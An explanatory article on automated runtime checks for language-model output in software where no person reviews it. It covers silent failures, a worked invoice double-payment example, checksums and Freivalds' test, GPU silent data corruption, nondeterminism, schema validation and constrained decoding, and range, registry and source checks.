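# Automated Runtime Checks for AI Failures: Catching Wrong Outputs When No Person Is Watching

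## Why errors go unseen when software uses an AI's output

Runtime checks are automated tests that ordinary software applies to the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model while the model is in use. They matter most where no person looks at that output. Companies now place AI models inside other software to sort documents, fill databases or start payments, and the model's answer usually goes directly to another program. That program can easily test whether the answer has the right form, but testing whether it is true is much harder. Unless an engineer has written a test for truth, the program continues even when the answer is wrong.

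Many of these systems run on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text one small piece at a time. They can answer a question or fill in a list of fields from a scanned document. Their wrong answers tend to be as fluent and orderly as their right ones.

An agent is a language model that works in steps and acts by calling tools. To search a database or move money, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of software and the values to pass to it, such as an account number and an amount. The ordinary code around the model, known as the harness, runs the request and returns the result, and the model produces its next step. Since every action goes through the harness, engineers can put checks there without changing the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API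 Failures* (2026) describes a harness with such checks, which can withhold a suspect value before the agent uses it in an answer.

### Chat and embedded use

In a chat, the user reads the reply and can reject it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) sorts business uses of agents by their distance from the customer (direct, mediated and background) and calls failure in direct uses "immediate and visible".

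People reading a chatbot's replies notice only the errors they can recognise. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts how a New York attorney filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. Both men had the false text in front of them. Still, a reader can at least doubt a reply, look something up or ask again.

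When an AI is embedded in software, no person has the chance to notice an error in its output. The program parses the output, splitting the text into fields and checking that each holds the expected type of value, and then acts on it. If the date field holds a date and the amount field holds a number, parsing succeeds, even if the amount is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result that arrives in the expected form, with no error signal. Most software faults are easier to notice because a program crashes, a request times out, or the next program cannot parse a reply, and somebody gets an alert.

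Operations teams usually watch error codes, uptime (the share of time a service responds) and latency (how long it takes to respond). On the web, a reply carries a status code, and code 200 means that the server handled the request normally. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in language-model services, points out that common monitoring tools such as Prometheus and Datadog count a request as a success if it returns code 200 within an acceptable time. These measurements cover only the delivery of the answer. A wrong answer arrives as quickly as a right one and with the same code, so the dashboard doesn't show the error.

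An error can start outside the model. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four requests to one commercial search service that can filter by job seniority and number of employees. The correct request used "vp" for seniority and "51,200", with a comma, for the size range, and it returned 28,417 results. When they replaced "vp" with "vice_president", the service returned 0. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen, it returned 160,884, the same number as when they left out the size filter. The server had evidently dropped the filter it could not parse and run a broader search. All four replies had code 200 and no error message. An agent that received the 0 could well report that no such executives exist, and one that received 160,884 would have a figure more than five times too high.

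In *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, an opinion piece for the IEEE Computer Society, Vardhan (2026) argues that most real-world AI failures start in the systems around the model. A team upstream changes the layout of a data table, a feed goes stale, or routing software sends requests to the wrong version of a model, and the model then works as designed on bad input. The article gives no counts, so "most" is the author's judgement. These problems do occur, though, and testing the model alone will not expose them.

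It is hard to say how common silent failures are. Bajaj classed an incident as silent if it was discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later, and found that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent. The share was almost the same in a larger set of 50 that includes synthetic composites. The 53% figure does not give the rate in working systems, because public incidents include only failures that somebody eventually discovered and thought worth a lawsuit or a report.

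Bajaj also distinguishes between failures that no signal available to the system would reveal and failures that are detectable but go unseen because no one has installed the right measurement. Most of the failures in Bajaj's set that came from drifting models, faulty connections between a model and other software, or poor evaluation were of the second kind, so an added check could have caught them.

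### Recruits on the wrong training course

In the autumn of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people without a right to stay in the country, was trying to hire 12,000 officers. It used an AI tool to scan résumés for applicants who had already worked in law enforcement. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, those recruits needed only four weeks of online training. The Daily Beast reports that everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course in person at a federal centre in Georgia, covering immigration law and firearms.

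The tool put most new applicants into the experienced group. Futurism reports that it classed any résumé containing the word "officer" as experienced, including those of mall security officers and people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Some of these recruits reached field offices before the agency understood what had happened and began calling people back for more training.

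All three accounts rely on a January 2026 NBC News report that cites two anonymous officials. The officials said the tool had misjudged most new applicants. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, called the episode a "snag" that it had since fixed. According to The Daily Beast, the department said the error affected about 200 hires and nobody went on enforcement duty untrained. Both claims about the scale could be true, since many applicants are never hired, but no public count shows how many people the error affected.

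The short course offered little training even for the people it was meant for. MPR News' *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026) describes a December 2026 report by the department's inspector general on the hiring drive. The virtual programme for experienced recruits had replaced a 29-day in-person course. The vast majority finished the virtual programme in under ten days, and five people finished in under two hours.

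The software detected no error because each output was one of two permitted answers, experienced or not, and the next step in the process could use either. The answers looked odd only when taken together, because a general recruitment campaign was apparently producing a majority of trained police officers. Comparing the count of each answer with the counts from an earlier intake would probably have led someone to question the results within days.

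### One wrong invoice

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a day. A language model reads each one, extracts the payee, line items, tax and total, and triggers the payment through a tool call. It makes an error on 1% of the invoices, or 100 a day, and no one reads them. These numbers are invented, but in PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), John Landy, chief technology officer of the payments company Billtrust, warns of 100 problems a day from the same error rate.

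In one of those 100 cases, a supplier sends an invoice with two line items, €950 and €250. Tax at 20% adds €240, so the total is €1,440. Lower down, the supplier also prints the customer's account balance, €2,910, which includes an earlier invoice for €1,470 that the company is already paying separately.

1. The harness receives the file and sends it to the model with a list of the fields to fill in.
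2. The model returns a tidy record. The payee, line items and tax are correct. In the field for the total it has put the account balance, €2,910.
3. The harness parses the record. Every field is present and the total is a number, so parsing succeeds.
4. The model issues a tool call to pay the supplier €2,910, and the harness runs it.
5. The bank transfers the money and returns a confirmation.

The company has now paid €1,470 twice. Its dashboard shows one more invoice processed, at normal speed, with no errors. The company may discover the mistake when the supplier returns the money or an auditor compares the accounts, or it may never discover it. If this happens to 100 invoices a day, the company will have about 3,000 faulty records after 30 days. A clerk could correct each day's faulty invoices without much trouble if someone could identify them.

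Double payment is a realistic error. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reports figures from Trustmi, a company that sells payment protection, on $240 billion of business payments over one year. Trustmi says it stopped $5 billion in errors before the money left, or one dollar in every 48. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of that value, data-entry mistakes 20% and currency mismatches another 20%, while the rest involved the wrong business entity or a missing step. These are a vendor's figures about the value of its own product, and they cover business payments in general rather than AI extraction, but they are still useful as a list of what goes wrong with invoices.

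### Five places to put a check

A check is one automated test of an output, an action or a resulting state. A monitor is the component that runs checks continuously while the system is in use. Engineers can place checks at five points along the path from the document to the bank.

| Position | What the check examines | A test for the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The material on its way to the model | Is the file complete and legible? |
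| Output | The record that the model returns | Do the line items and the tax add up to the total? |
| Proposed action | The tool call, before the harness runs it | Is the payment under the limit for this supplier? |
| Resulting state | The accounts after the action | Do payments to this supplier match what it has billed? |
| Many outputs | Counts and averages over hours or days | Has the average payment to this supplier jumped? |

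The €2,910 invoice passes the input check because nothing is wrong with the document. A check on the output can catch the error by adding the amounts, since €950, €250 and €240 make €1,440, not €2,910. A check on the proposed action is the last chance to stop the payment. A check that can stop an action before it takes effect is called a gate. But a gate with a limit of, say, €10,000 would let this payment through, because €2,910 is an ordinary amount.

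A check on the resulting state can expose an error only if it compares that state with data the error has not affected. The company has paid the supplier €1,470 and then €2,910, a total of €4,380, but the real bills come to €2,910. If the accounting software takes the billed amount from the supplier's own statement, the check reveals the €1,470 overpayment. If it takes that amount from the model's extraction, the books show €4,380 both billed and paid, so they balance and the check misses the error.

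A check across many outputs won't find this invoice either if it is a lone mistake, but it becomes useful when mistakes share a cause. If the supplier adopts a new invoice template that makes the model get the figure wrong every time, the average payment to that supplier will rise sharply, even though each payment looks plausible. The résumé tool produced this kind of pattern.

### How checks go wrong

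A check can let a wrong result through, which is a miss, or flag a correct one, which is a false alarm. Suppose a check flags 250 of the day's 10,000 invoices, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. It has missed 20 bad invoices and raised 170 false alarms. Those false alarms are under 2% of the correct invoices but more than two-thirds of everything flagged. When errors are rare, false alarms normally make up a large share of the flags, because even a small false-alarm rate applies to a very large number of correct results.

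The effect of the alarms depends on what the system does with them. If it holds back every flagged invoice, it pays 9,750 of the 10,000 automatically. Its coverage, the share of cases in which it gives an answer instead of withholding one, is then 97.5%. The error rate among paid invoices drops from 1% to about 0.2%. A stricter check would probably lower both the error rate and coverage. An error rate means little without the coverage, since a system that withheld everything would make no wrong payments but would be useless.

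A check is also software and can break, for example when the supplier database it consults is offline or a change of format crashes it. A fail-open system proceeds when a check breaks, and a fail-closed system stops. If the invoice system fails open, payments keep going out on time but without that check, and unless someone has arranged an alert, the broken check goes unnoticed, as do the errors it was meant to catch. Failing closed prevents wrong payments but may leave 10,000 suppliers' bills unpaid by the evening. A company can choose by amount, letting a €40 stationery bill through unchecked but holding a six-figure one.

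## What a checksum guarantees, and what can stand in for one on AI output

A checksum is a short number that a sender computes from data and sends with it, so that the receiver can tell whether the data changed on the way. Operators of AI systems routinely use checksums, for example to confirm that a model file downloaded intact. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only whether a copy matches its original.

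Suppose a sender wants to transmit the digits 31 74 08 56. The sender adds the four pairs, gets 169, appends the last two digits of the sum and transmits 31 74 08 56 69. The receiver repeats the addition. If noise on the line has turned 74 into 47, the receiver's sum is 142, and 42 does not match 69.

There are a hundred possible two-digit checksums, so an error that scrambles the message at random will still produce a match about one time in a hundred. A checksum of k bits has 2^k possible values, so a random error passes it with a probability of about 1 in 2^k, or roughly one in four billion for 32 bits. Errors that aren't random can pass more often. For example, swapping 31 and 74 leaves a plain sum unchanged, so practical checksums also depend on each digit's position. Engineers use cryptographic hashes to detect deliberate changes to files. These are long checksums designed so that nobody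 can feasibly construct a second file with the same value.

All of this assumes that a correct original exists, and a model's answer has none. When the model in the invoice example entered €2,910 as the total, the system had no correct record to compare it with. The harness could have used a checksum to confirm that the model's record reached the bank unchanged, but the company would still have paid the wrong amount.

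### Checking a result without repeating the work

Even without an original to compare against, a program can sometimes test a result directly, and for some tasks the test takes much less computation than producing the result. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a search, but checking that 89 and 97 do takes one multiplication.

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described such a test for matrix multiplication, the operation on which language models spend most of their computing. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, a computer takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a program returns a matrix C as the product of A and B, and all three have n rows and n columns. Freivalds' test goes as follows:

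1. Choose a random vector r, a list of n numbers that are each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r. This gives Cr.
4. If the two lists differ, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with a new r until the remaining risk is small enough.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A faulty program returns 52 in place of 50. With n = 2 there are only four possible vectors:

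| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 52) | mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 95) | mismatch |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and for larger matrices at least half do. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row and some column j. The test passes only if multiplying this difference by r gives all zeros. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the result for d's row by d, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. A single trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2^k, which is below one in a million for 20 trials.

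Freivalds' test is an exact check, meaning one that a correct result always passes if the check's assumptions hold. The test assumes exact arithmetic, which AI hardware doesn't provide.

Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, while the textbook method of computing the product takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million against 69 billion. Until recently, an undiscovered method might have brought multiplying down to almost as few operations as checking, and many researchers expected that the number could be pushed arbitrarily close to n². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that the lowest achievable power of n is 9/4. OpenAI formalised this statement about the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The result implies that checking takes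 fewer operations than computing in principle as well as in practice, and that the gap widens as the matrices grow. The theorem doesn't make real software any faster, because it concerns rates of growth.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized the idea in 1989, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their program checker takes a program, an input and the program's output for that input. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always raise an alarm if this particular output is wrong. The checker may call the program again on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also wanted it to run much faster than the program itself, so that a programmer couldn't just write the same calculation twice and perhaps repeat the same mistake.

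One example is a program that decides whether two networks have the same wiring when the node labels are ignored. Suppose it outputs "different". To test that answer without solving the problem itself, the checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result has the same wiring as the first of the original two. If the networks differ, a correct program's replies always match the checker's pick. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network was picked, so each reply has only a 1 in 2 chance of matching. A wrong "different" therefore has a 1 in 2^k chance of passing k rounds.

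Freivalds' test and the network checker both rely on an exact mathematical definition of the right answer. "The amount this supplier has billed" has no such definition. It depends on what a document means, and reading the document is the task the company gave the model. A programmer can still look for relations that any correct answer must satisfy, such as line items that add up to the total, but a wrong answer may satisfy those too.

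### Checksums inside the hardware

Literal checksums do have a place in AI systems, in the arithmetic that produces the answer. Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A manufacturing defect, wear or radiation can make a chip return a wrong number without any error signal, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes in memory protect stored numbers but don't catch mistakes in the calculation.

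In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham proposed a remedy called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Before multiplying, the software adds up each column of A and attaches the sums as an extra row. In the example above, that row is (4, 6). Multiplying it by B gives (62, 72), which matches the column sums of the correct product. If the chip has produced 52 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 74, and the mismatch reveals the fault. Row sums work in the same way. The bad entry is where the failing row and column meet, and the software can correct it.

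The row-sum version is Freivalds' test with a vector of ones in place of a random vector. It needs only one comparison, but it loses the guarantee that a wrong product passes k random rounds with probability at most 1 in 2^k, because two errors in the same row can cancel out.

Rounding is a bigger problem. Computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is still 1,000, because 1,004 needs four digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 three times leaves the total at 1,000, but adding the three 4s together first gives 12, and 1,000 plus 12 rounds to 1,010. A checksum adds the same numbers in a different order, so the two results differ slightly even on a healthy chip, and engineers have to choose a threshold below which they ignore a mismatch.

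The standard formula for that threshold does not work for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Each number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size, and seven mantissa bits that hold its digits. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the mismatch in about 80 million row comparisons on a healthy GPU and set the threshold so that roughly one multiplication in a million would raise a false alarm. Khosla then flipped bits in the finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76%, against a target of 90% announced before the experiment. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest three bits of the mantissa. Those flips changed a number by up to about 3%, too little to distinguish from the rounding error in a long sum. Lowering the threshold would not help, because healthy multiplications would then set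 off the alarm.

Real faults may be harder to catch than these. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes, the invalid values that software often screens for, and about half were zeros. When bits flipped, the low mantissa bits, which Khosla's check misses, flipped more often than the exponent bits.

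The one test on broken machines supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested servers that a cloud provider had removed from production because they produced silent errors. As Khosla reports, their checksum test found nothing on 14 of 15 such machines, and they attributed this to errors small enough to pass as rounding. Their experiment used a more precise number format than Khosla's. Fault tolerance of this kind is a first filter that adds little computation, but a clean result doesn't prove that the hardware is healthy.

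### Effects on answers and on training

Many faults that escape detection do no visible harm. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) flipped between 1 and 256 bits at a time while four language models answered maths and reading questions. In most runs, the model produced exactly the same text as it did without the fault. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit in every run of three models on 13 tasks, and accuracy dropped by at most about five percentage points. The effect depended heavily on which bit flipped. In one test of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell to about 63% when the flip hit the top exponent bit but stayed above 80% for every other bit.

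Because damage is so uneven, engineers can save money by protecting only the sensitive parts. In the first of those two studies, full checksum verification added about 6–13% to the running time and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. Huang and colleagues applied checksums to about 31% of the matrix work, mainly the steps that compress many numbers into fewer, and recovered 80–90% of the accuracy lost to faults.

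Altenbernd and colleagues also tried a simpler test, based on the fact that no entry of a product can be larger than the length of its row times the length of its column. In the small example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the entry can't exceed 50, and a value of 52 must be wrong. Real rows and columns are seldom so well aligned, so the limit is usually far above the true value. Even so, on ordinary models the test kept 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults and added less than 5% to the running time. It kept only 55% on routers, the small components that decide which part of a "mixture-of-experts" model handles each piece of text, probably because a slight error is enough to change a router's decision.

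An error in training can outlast the calculation that caused it, since each step builds on the model left by the previous step. Ma and colleagues found that most disturbances from faulty servers were small, but that models trained on those servers could still end up with different internal values from models trained on healthy ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector that repeats a suspicious step before updating the model. The detector caught 71% of injected faults in one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught fewer than half of the faults that touched only ten numbers.

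Public figures on how often silent corruption happens also come from training. Tung and colleagues cite reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and that it occurred every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini. In the question-answering experiments, researchers introduced the faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often faults occur in everyday use.

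### Why two healthy runs disagree

Running each request on two machines and comparing the answers bit by bit does not work as an alternative, because the answers often differ even when both machines are healthy. A mismatch therefore does not show that either machine is faulty.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the software always pick the most probable token, so the answers should be identical every time.

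Repeated runs of a model on the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different completions, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of the city, but a bit-by-bit comparison would report a fault. Because no completion made up more than 7.8% of the total, two runs chosen at random would disagree more than nine times in ten. Runs are less likely to differ on a short output such as an invoice record, but a single near-tie between two tokens can still make them differ.

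Thinking Machines found that when a model gives different outputs for the same prompt, the usual cause is how servers group requests. Many engineers had blamed GPUs for finishing their parallel work in an unpredictable order. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. With the batch size unchanged, the same multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

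The solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With software rewritten to do this, all 1,000 completions were identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, even after some tuning, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

Comparing two runs can then reveal faulty hardware, though it doubles the computation. The runs need the same software version and the same type of chip, because a difference in either can change the rounding. They should also use two separate chips, since a chip with a permanent defect may well repeat its mistake. For temporary faults, Huang and colleagues tried a variant that needs less computation. It generates only the first token twice and starts again if the two differ. This detected 82% of the faults that would have reduced accuracy, and it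 lengthened the wait for the first token by about 3%.

### Correct arithmetic and wrong answers

Suppose the invoice company verifies the model file against its checksum, protects every matrix multiplication and runs each invoice on two chips. The model again mistakes the account balance for the total. Both runs return €2,910 and every checksum matches, because the hardware has executed the model correctly. Cryptographers have also developed proofs that let a customer verify that a remote server ran the agreed program, but the server could supply a valid proof for €2,910 as well. All these methods show that a computation was carried out as specified, but a language model's specification doesn't require its answers to be true.

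Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark worked out the general point for computer networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from disk, the network carries it, and the second computer writes it to its own disk. Any of these stages can damage the data, and so can the computers' memory. However reliable the network is, the program still has to compare the finished copy with the original, because only that comparison covers the whole path. Checks along the way are useful mainly for efficiency, because catching an error early can avoid having to send a long file again.

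The paper backs this up with a case from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Programmers there relied on a network that verified a checksum on every link between gateway computers. One gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its memory. The link checksums didn't cover that step, so the gateway sent the damaged data on with a valid checksum. Over time the fault corrupted source files for an operating system, and the files' owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printouts.

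In the invoice system, the model is in the same position as the faulty gateway. It produces the wrong total, and every checksum computed afterwards matches that wrong total. The full path runs from the supplier's bill to the money that leaves the account. A check on the resulting state covers this whole path if it takes the billed amount from the supplier's own statement rather than from the model.

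## Checks on format, range and source

The checks that need the least computation examine one output by itself or compare it with the input document or a list of known values. Ordinary code can run them in a fraction of a second, without another model or a record of past results.

### Schema validation

A language model whose output goes to other software usually returns JSON, a text format in which each value follows the name of its field, as in "total": 1440. A schema is a machine-readable description of the JSON that the receiving program expects. It lists each field and its type, such as number, date or text, and marks the required fields. A validator compares the output with the schema and rejects it if a required field is missing or a value has the wrong type.

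In the invoice system, validation would stop a record with no payee or with "see attached" as the total, but it would still accept a total of €2,910.

Engineers often let a field hold "null", the JSON code for no value, because real documents can have blank fields. But if the schema allows null in every field, a record containing only nulls is valid, which can hide a complete failure. In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a test of document-extraction systems, a commercial service called Extend returned only nulls for seven large sheets and reported no error. The invoice company could allow null for a discount but not for the payee or the total.

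### Constrained decoding

A validator can reject a malformed output only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing one in the first place, by intervening each time the model chooses a token:

1. Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text.
2. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
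3. A parser that has followed the text so far works out which tokens may come next. After an opening brace, in the example that *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives, only a quotation mark or a closing brace is legal.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks the next token from them.
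6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the text is complete.

Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the XGrammar engine computes many of the masks in advance (*XGrammar-2*, 2026).

Suppose the model has just written "total": for the example invoice, and the schema requires a number. For simplicity, each amount here is a single token.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
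|---|---|---|
| € | 50% | 0% |
| 2910 | 30% | 67% |
| 1440 | 15% | 33% |
| approximately | 5% | 0% |

Masking leaves the wrong total twice as likely as the right one, because the grammar rules out a currency sign but contains no information about which number is the total.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that if the parser is exact, any output the model completes will fit the grammar. But a model that reaches its length limit halfway through a long list still leaves a broken record. Providers also reject some schemas. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models 35 documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the providers' own constrained modes. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs in 42 attempts when it was only part of the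 prompt.

Masking can also force a wrong value into a valid record. Suppose the schema allows only "United Kingdom" and "Ireland" as the supplier's country, and an invoice arrives from the United States. The model gives "United States" a probability of 59%, "Ireland" 40% and "United Kingdom" 1%. "United" is an allowed first token, so it keeps its combined 60%. The mask then removes "States", which leaves "Kingdom" as the only possible next token. As a result, the record will list the United Kingdom 60% of the time, although the model gave that answer a probability of only 1%.

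If the software could choose between the two complete answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, "United Kingdom" would come up only once in 41 times. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that this would require weighting each token by the chance that a valid answer follows it, which usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Adding "other" to the list is simpler and gives the model a valid answer when no country fits.

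### Whether a required format makes answers worse

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that restricting models to formats such as JSON lowered their accuracy on reasoning tasks by 10–15%, according to *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026). Researchers have since disagreed about the cause.

The mask is one possible cause. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) argues that renormalising heavily distorts the model's choices when the legal tokens initially had little probability, and that these distortions accumulate over a long output.

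In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this by running the same prompts with and without a mask. They gave maths, science and logic questions to six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy, or improved, when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths when a grammar forced it to write XML, a format similar in purpose to JSON, because it filled in placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

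Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend the mask with a short proof in *Constrained Decoding*. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer. At each step, masking divides the probability of the next correct token by Z, the combined probability of all legal tokens. The probability of the whole correct answer therefore becomes P/(Z₁ × Z₂ × …), which is at least P because Z is never more than 1. In the invoice example, the probability of 1440 rose from 15% to 33%. The proof assumes that the correct answer is legal, which was not true for the American supplier.

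In experiments on small open-weight models, constrained outputs matched or beat unconstrained ones when the prompt and format were the same. Rules about the answer's range or length raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. That gain came from word puzzles in which the researchers knew how many letters the answer had, and few business documents contain such a precise clue.

The proof also takes the model's reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover a model that has to reason while filling in the form. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to doing both at once. In its experiments, accuracy recovered whenever the model could reason freely before writing the structured answer, and models with spare capacity lost nothing. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by having the model answer in plain text and then convert the answer. The mask therefore seems to be a minor cause, and engineers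 can avoid most of the harm by letting the model finish its reasoning first.

Constrained modes also have uneven effects on copying values out of a document, which takes less reasoning than solving a maths problem. When Ferguson and colleagues switched them on, GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while its score on research papers rose from zero to 32.3%. A company would have to test constrained modes on its own documents to know whether they help or hurt.

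### Valid records with wrong values

Several recent benchmarks score format and content separately. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The model with the most accurate values on ordinary text produced valid JSON 97.2% of the time but got 83.0% of the values right. The best accuracy for values was 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one meeting record, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". Enforcing the schema on the meeting transcripts changed value accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points in the three models tested.

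These figures probably overstate the errors that matter. The scoring required an exact match, so "United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American". The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They work for a company that sells one of the ranked models, though that model did not come first.

Newer systems do better on business documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on 370 documents in a separate benchmark also called *ExtractBench*. The best, their own company's product, scored 95.6% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing values, but a general coding agent running GPT-5.5 came close with 93.6%. Some models did much worse on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those over 50 pages, mostly because it left out whole records, which a check for valid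 JSON does not detect.

*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that one commercial extractor got 94% of invoice fields right. If errors were independent, about 54% of invoices with ten fields would be entirely correct. Errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the real share is probably higher.

### Range limits, lists and registries

An output can have a valid format and still contain wrong values, so engineers add rules for individual fields. A range limit sets a minimum and a maximum. Some European suppliers write €1.440 for one thousand four hundred and forty euros, and software that reads the point as a decimal will record €1.44. A minimum of €5 would stop that payment. A maximum of €10,000 would stop some overstated amounts but also hold up a genuine €12,000 payment for a machine.

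An allowed-value list works for fields with few possible answers. If the list of currencies contains "EUR" and "USD", the check catches "EURO" but not a dollar invoice the model marked "EUR". The same kind of list on a tool call would have rejected "vice_president" before the search service described earlier returned a misleading zero.

A registry check looks up an identifier in a record that the model did not write, such as the company's supplier database. It can catch an account number that looks right but belongs to nobody. If the model copies another registered supplier's number, the lookup succeeds, and the company pays the wrong firm unless the check also compares the names.

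Some identifiers include a checksum, such as the two check digits in an international bank account number (IBAN), which are computed from the rest of the number. In the invoice tests of *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), software extracted the IBAN correctly only 80% of the time, and the errors often came from confusing the digit 0 with the letter O. Verifying the check digits catches nearly all such misreadings without any lookup. Invoice amounts have no check digits, so this method can't catch errors in them.

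### Source checks

A source check tests whether an extracted value or quotation appears in the input document. The model returns each value with the exact words it relied on, and ordinary code searches the document for those words. If the model invents a total of €1,400, the search finds nothing and the harness can hold the invoice. The code first has to convert the model's output and the document text to a common form, or it will reject 1440 because the page has "€1,440.00".

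The search cannot show whether the passage supports the value. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes systems at the drug companies Bayer and Roche that extract data from old reports and return the supporting text and page number with each value. Human reviewers found that the model sometimes used a section that did not contain the answer and sometimes misread the right section. In both cases, the quoted words may well be in the document.

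Source checks also raise false alarms. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), the verification step deleted many correct entries, mainly because the information was spread over several passages instead of appearing in one continuous quotation. Asking for an exact location adds errors too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scored 84.9% for returning a correct value with the right page, but 46.4% for a correct value with the right position on the page.

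Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used several of these checks together in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*. Their software reads physics papers and collects measurements of how crystals respond to a voltage. It checks labels, units, plausible ranges and supporting quotations, and applies one rule from crystal physics. In one run it held back or rejected 402 of 816 values. Nearly half of the 402 had a label the software could not recognise, and some of these were probably correct values in unusual notation.

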